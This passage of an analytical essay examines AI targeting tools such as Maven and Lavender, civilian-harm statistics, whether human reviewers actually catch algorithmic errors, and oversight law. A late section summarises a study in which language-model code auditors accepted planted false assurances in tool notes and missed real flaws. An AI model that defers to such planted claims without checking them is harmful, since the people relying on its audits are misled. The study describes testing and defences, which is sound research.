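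Maven could have done so if staff treated its recommendation as a separate check. Suppose one database entry in 200 is badly out of date. A list of 1,000 sites would then contain about five such errors. An officer who believes that Maven has independently removed nine errors in ten would expect fewer than one to remain. But if Maven's description of each site comes from the same database, its recommendation is no evidence that the description is right, and all five errors are still on the list. The officer would be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with one shadow on an X-ray.

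This would fit what Bloomberg's sources said about misplaced confidence, but no published account describes what the staff believed. The investigators could find out by checking whether the warnings appeared on the same screen as the recommendation. They could also compare how often staff rechecked old entries that Maven had recommended with how often they rechecked others of the same age. That comparison may be hard to make for this war because Maven supported nearly every strike.

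On the evidence so far, an out-of-date record and a rushed approval are enough to explain the strike. Trust in Maven may well have made people less likely to catch the error, but the case for automation bias depends on accounts from a few unnamed people whose exact words are not public.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff use more public information about civilian activity near targets. Central Command has also tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

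These changes address the right problem, because a program that compared old and new images of the compound might have detected the wall and the play area. They also fit Albergotti's argument that more AI could have prevented the strike. But Maven cannot correct the official databases, so the wrong entry may stay there until a person changes it. More flags will also help little if commanders bypass them, as they reportedly did with the warnings in February.

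### Has AI reduced civilian harm overall?

A single disaster can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous, just as one killing after a low VioGén grade can't show how accurate the grades are. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, attempts a broader test. It compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition programs arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row is derived from them.

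| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19.

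The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this rise may be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

In March 2017, President Trump also reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that commanders had previously needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but now needed only reasonable certainty. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the danger of each one. The looser rules were already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period, so comparing the two periods doesn't separate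 the effect of the rules from that of Maven.

A better design would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes in the same months that did not. But the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, and it may not be able to. A spokesperson claimed that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm.

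Shabibi also describes a case in which the software apparently worked as intended and civilians may have died as a result. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal error was a judgement about who was inside.

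The military argues mainly that Maven leads to better and faster decisions. Cooper said that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise", and a Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to protecting civilians in war. CSIS thinks the platform can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous. This is plausible if staff use the time saved to check again who is near the target. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is more sceptical, arguing in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that armed forces chain several AI programs together, so the errors of one feed into the next. If four programs are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only 81 per cent of the time, unless somebody catches the mistakes in between.

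A more accurate system can still increase total harm if it leads to many more strikes. If AI makes ten times as many strikes possible and commanders carry them all out, the average number of civilians harmed per strike has to fall by more than 90 per cent before total harm falls. In Somalia, strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, so that average would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the number of deaths the same, but the average rose.

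A defender of Maven could reply that strikes per day is the wrong measure, because an army that destroys its targets faster may end the war sooner and carry out fewer strikes in all. That is possible, but nobody has published figures that could be used to test it, and the Pentagon would need better counts of civilian deaths than it has collected so far.

### Lavender

Israel reportedly used AI in Gaza to select people rather than buildings. Citing Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for everyone it marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly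 to confirm that the person was a man. This check would catch very few errors, since most of the people wrongly marked were presumably also men.

The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the fault lies mainly with the commanders who allowed such short reviews, rather than with automation bias. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports the army's claim that its AI systems make strikes more precise, and argues that the systems have also sped up civilian deaths by speeding up the war. Both could be true, since a system can make the average strike more precise and still add to the death toll by making many more strikes possible.

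## Whether human oversight makes an unreliable estimate safe

The officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was a human check. So was the screener in Allegheny County who noticed that a family's score was too low. Agencies often answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That answer rests on an argument with four premises:

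1. The reviewer has evidence that the tool did not use.
2. She can recognise when the tool is wrong.
3. She has the time and authority to act on what she sees.
4. She stays skilled enough to judge cases without the tool.

If all four conditions hold, the reviewer stops most of the tool's errors before they hurt anyone. Suppose a tool errs in 10 per cent of cases. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of those errors leaves 2 per cent of cases wrong, but if deference to the tool cuts her catch rate to 30 per cent, 7 per cent stay wrong. An agency that approved the tool expecting 20 errors in 1,000 decisions would get 70.

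She can also add errors by overriding good advice. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors she catches and *f* the share of its correct outputs she wrongly overrides. The share of final decisions that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If she wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct outputs, the total rises from 2 to 6.5 per cent for the alert reviewer and from 7 to 11.5 per cent for the deferential one. The agency would then make fewer errors without the deferential reviewer. Review reduces errors only if

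*f* < *ec* / (1 − *e*).

With a 10 per cent error rate and a 30 per cent catch rate, she can afford to override about 3 per cent of the correct outputs. If the tool errs in only 2 per cent of cases, even a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of its errors can afford less than 2 per cent. (The formula counts all errors alike. A commander who needlessly rejects ten sound targets but spares a school has made the total worse and has still done far more good than harm.)

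### Evidence, time and authority

Reviewers' access to independent evidence depends mostly on where they work. Allegheny's screeners had plenty of it, but the staff who reviewed the school in Minab may have had little beyond the database entry that Maven also used. A reviewer who sees only the tool's inputs can catch errors in its reasoning but will miss almost all errors in the inputs themselves.

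The time reviewers can spend on each recommendation depends on staffing. If an office receives 300 recommendations a day and each takes ten minutes to check, it needs about seven full-time reviewers. If it employs two, they have about three minutes for each.

In some jobs, adding staff would not improve human oversight. Jovchevski and colleagues recall that American Patriot missile crews fired on a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The crews followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed errors in some of its displays. A crew that believes a missile is coming has only seconds to decide what a faulty display means.

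A reviewer can also have authority on paper but little in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that some organisations demand a lengthy justification from staff who depart from a recommendation but none from those who accept it. Because disagreeing takes more work, staff may stop objecting even when they have good reasons.

### Recognising the tool's errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm's output. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the reviewer can override the tool, understands how it works and weighs other evidence. Green argues that research gives little reason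 to expect people to do any of this reliably. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes bad tools seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to have a score that may only accompany decisions judges would reach anyway. To improve sentencing, the score has to change some sentences, and judges then have to be able to catch its errors.

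Green's criticism of the policies is strong, because they assume something that policymakers could have tested. But the evidence on human oversight is more mixed than Green suggests. Green acknowledges Allegheny's screeners as an exception, and the social workers in the later trial by Grimon and Mills are another.

Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign of real oversight. Arithmetic supports the criticism, because if a tool errs in 2 per cent of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 10 per cent, at least four in five of those overrides are mistakes.

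*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI work together. It pools 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and measures differences in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks that involved a choice between fixed options, as most decisions about harm do.

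The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
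| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, an expert can make good use of a mediocre tool. But agencies usually adopt a harm estimate because it is more accurate than their staff, and in that situation adding a person tended to lower accuracy. Human review might still be worthwhile if it prevented the worst errors, but the meta-analysis can't settle that because it measured average performance, mostly on tasks much less serious than a child's removal.

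Reviewers' knowledge can still be useful in these cases. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* combined human and machine classifications by formula instead of letting one overrule the other. A person paired with a more accurate program could still do better than several such programs combined. People therefore often have something to add but are poor at deciding when to add it. An agency could ask a reviewer for her own probability and let software combine it with the tool's. That might well be more accurate, but she would no longer make the final decision, as she is supposed to under most oversight policies.

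Reviews of the research disagree about whether people more often rely on AI too much or too little. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes over-reliance as the most frequent problem in experiments, while *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a later systematic review that found under-reliance more common. An agency therefore can't assume it knows which mistake its own staff are more likely to make.

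### Whether reviewers stay skilled

People who usually decide with an AI's help may get worse at deciding without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. The centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

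A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But patients were not randomly assigned, so those examined without AI may have differed from the earlier patients.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. That last rate was no different from their starting point once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

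Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully while they have the tool and recover once they stop using it. If so, this would weaken human oversight, because a reviewer works with the tool every day.

Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. None of the three studies measured how well doctors catch an AI's errors, and none covered screeners or targeting analysts, who may wait years to learn whether they were right.

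### Ways to improve the check

Researchers have tried many ways to help people catch an AI's errors without rejecting its good advice. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, such measures helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) suggest that some measures backfire because they make the AI seem better suited to the task than it is.

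| Remedy | How it should help | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The reviewer forms her own view before the tool can influence it | More effort in every case |
| Explanations | She can spot a bad reason | Wrong advice may become more persuasive |
| Displayed uncertainty | She checks hardest where the tool is least sure | Misleading if the tool is overconfident |
| Training on the tool's failures | She learns which cases it gets wrong | Needs known outcomes, and goes out of date |
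| Flags without recommendations | She has to decide what the risk calls for | Good tools lose influence too |
| Reflection machines | Software questions her before she accepts the output | Takes time and may become routine |
| Abstention | The tool gives no estimate in unfamiliar cases | She faces the hardest cases alone |
| A second AI | Another program checks the estimate | It may make the same mistakes |

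In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. These three methods worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

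| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI's suggestion after a delay or request | 57% | 27% |

The delay more than tripled success on the questions the AI got wrong, although people without AI still did much better on them. The overall score did not change. These averages imply that success fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if following the AI's wrong answers is more dangerous than missing its correct ones.

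Participants found the system more complex when they had to wait or ask. Those who trusted the AI more and liked using it more also did worse when it was wrong, so an office that picks the design its staff prefer may choose badly.

Forcing people to think has already failed in a setting much closer to harm estimates. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Three ways of making them think did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike demanding mental work.

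Explanations have more often failed to improve people's accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive. People working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. When people saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, accuracy was 88 per cent. The highlighting helped people when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong. On a similar task with book reviews, even explanations written by an expert did not significantly improve accuracy.

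Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that earlier experiments on AI explanations had mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task itself. In their five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them was easier than doing the task. A screener can check the explanation "three earlier referrals" by opening the family's file, but she can't easily check a list of 126 weighted variables. Explanations written by a language model may not help either, since *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that they did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance.

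The beer review experiment is encouraging about showing uncertainty, because people who saw the AI's confidence did better than either the AI or people working alone. But the researchers had recalibrated that confidence beforehand, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Vaccaro and colleagues found no general benefit from showing confidence. The Air Force's targeting program was overconfident, so showing its confidence would have steered reviewers away from the cases that most needed checking.

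The other remedies may depend on people learning from outcomes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants in only ten of them were told the right answers as they went along. When people received both explanations and feedback, they tended to outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by about the same amount. No experiment had varied the feedback, so the difference may have other causes.

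It is hard to give reviewers feedback on harms that take years to appear or that nobody counts. An agency could instead train them on closed cases, including many that the tool got wrong. That seems more promising than warning them about automation bias, which Green notes can persist despite training and explicit instructions to check.

One easy change is to have the model flag a risk instead of recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, people followed a biased model when it recommended calling the police, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence. Clinicians still used an unbiased model's flags to some extent. These results are consistent with the trial by Grimon and Mills, which had no default.

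Jovchevski and colleagues favour reflection machines, programs that question the reviewer instead of advising her, for example by asking why the tool reached its conclusion or what else could explain the symptoms. A related idea is the "defeater", a display of evidence against the recommendation, such as laboratory results that point to a different disease. Central Command's new flags for inconsistent intelligence are similar. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may come to click through the questions, that too many defeaters would overwhelm them, and that neither tool suits decisions made in seconds. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no trial of their own.

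Letting a tool abstain reduces errors only if the reviewer can judge the withheld cases well enough herself. Suppose a tool would be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 30 of these errors, leaving 70. Now suppose the tool withholds its estimate in 100 unfamiliar cases that would have included 50 of its errors. She catches 15 of the other 50 errors, leaving 35. If she gets 20 of the withheld cases wrong, the total is 55, down from 70. If she gets 50 wrong, as the tool would have, the total rises to 85.

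### A second AI as the checker

A second program doesn't get tired and can check every case. If a tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a person catches 80 per cent of its errors, 2 per cent of cases remain wrong. Adding a program that also catches 80 per cent of the errors, independently of the person, reduces that to 0.4 per cent. But if the program catches only errors that the person would have caught anyway, the share stays at 2 per cent.

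A program can also defer to another program. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in computer code. The models received notes in the style of a tool that inspects code without running it. Some of the notes were false. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was there, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted either by reading the code. The study covered 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies and 16,572 audits.

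False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and for some models they improved it. One model disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When the researchers told it to check each claim separately, it refuted about three quarters of both kinds. It had been able to detect most of the false assurances but had not checked them, because an assurance suggests that no more checking is needed, while an alarm gives a model something to check.

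Telling the models to treat the notes with suspicion seemed to work at first, but the improvement did not hold up on new code. A separate checking step worked better, in which one call to the model tested every claim and the auditing model was then shown which claims the code contradicted. This raised accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent for one model, but required twice as many calls. For another model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Making the model judge first, as Buçinca and colleagues did with people, helped little against false assurances.

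This result matters for harm estimates because a low risk grade and a note that a building contains no civilians are both assurances. An AI checker may question a high score but let a dangerously low one through. This is an extrapolation, because Liu and Gao studied only code and did not test models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as auditors. The checking step also worked because the code was available to read, whereas an AI that checks a target against the database that produced it has nothing comparable to examine.

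### What the law requires

European data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. As Green points out, an agency could technically comply with this rule by having someone approve each output without looking at it. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

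Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police assessments of who may become a victim of crime, but a fixed formula like VioGén's may not count as AI under the Act.

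As passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. On either timetable, regulators have had little chance to show how strictly they will interpret Article 14.

These rules require more than a person's presence, and they cover much of the second and third premises. But overseers can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors they catch. Public bodies must describe their oversight arrangements in an impact assessment, but the assessment does not test whether those arrangements work. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt a tool.

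The Act does not cover military systems. The main rule for those systems is Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers the duty binding on every state. The duty is to check, so an officer who merely approves a recommendation has not met it. How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances, since staff who put a building on a target list weeks before a war can do far more than a crew under fire.

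Investigators usually apply this rule after people have died, and it doesn't specify in advance what share of errors human reviewers must catch. The same protocol requires states to review new weapons before using them, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon.

An agency could test its reviewers without waiting for the law by giving them closed cases, some with a deliberately wrong score, and counting how many errors they catch. Twenty wrong scores would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 30. The agency would also have to include correct scores, to see how often reviewers override those. Staff who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. Airports avoid this problem by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, so screeners can't tell when they are being tested.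 A child protection office can't put a false score on a real family's file, so its tests would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in their normal work.
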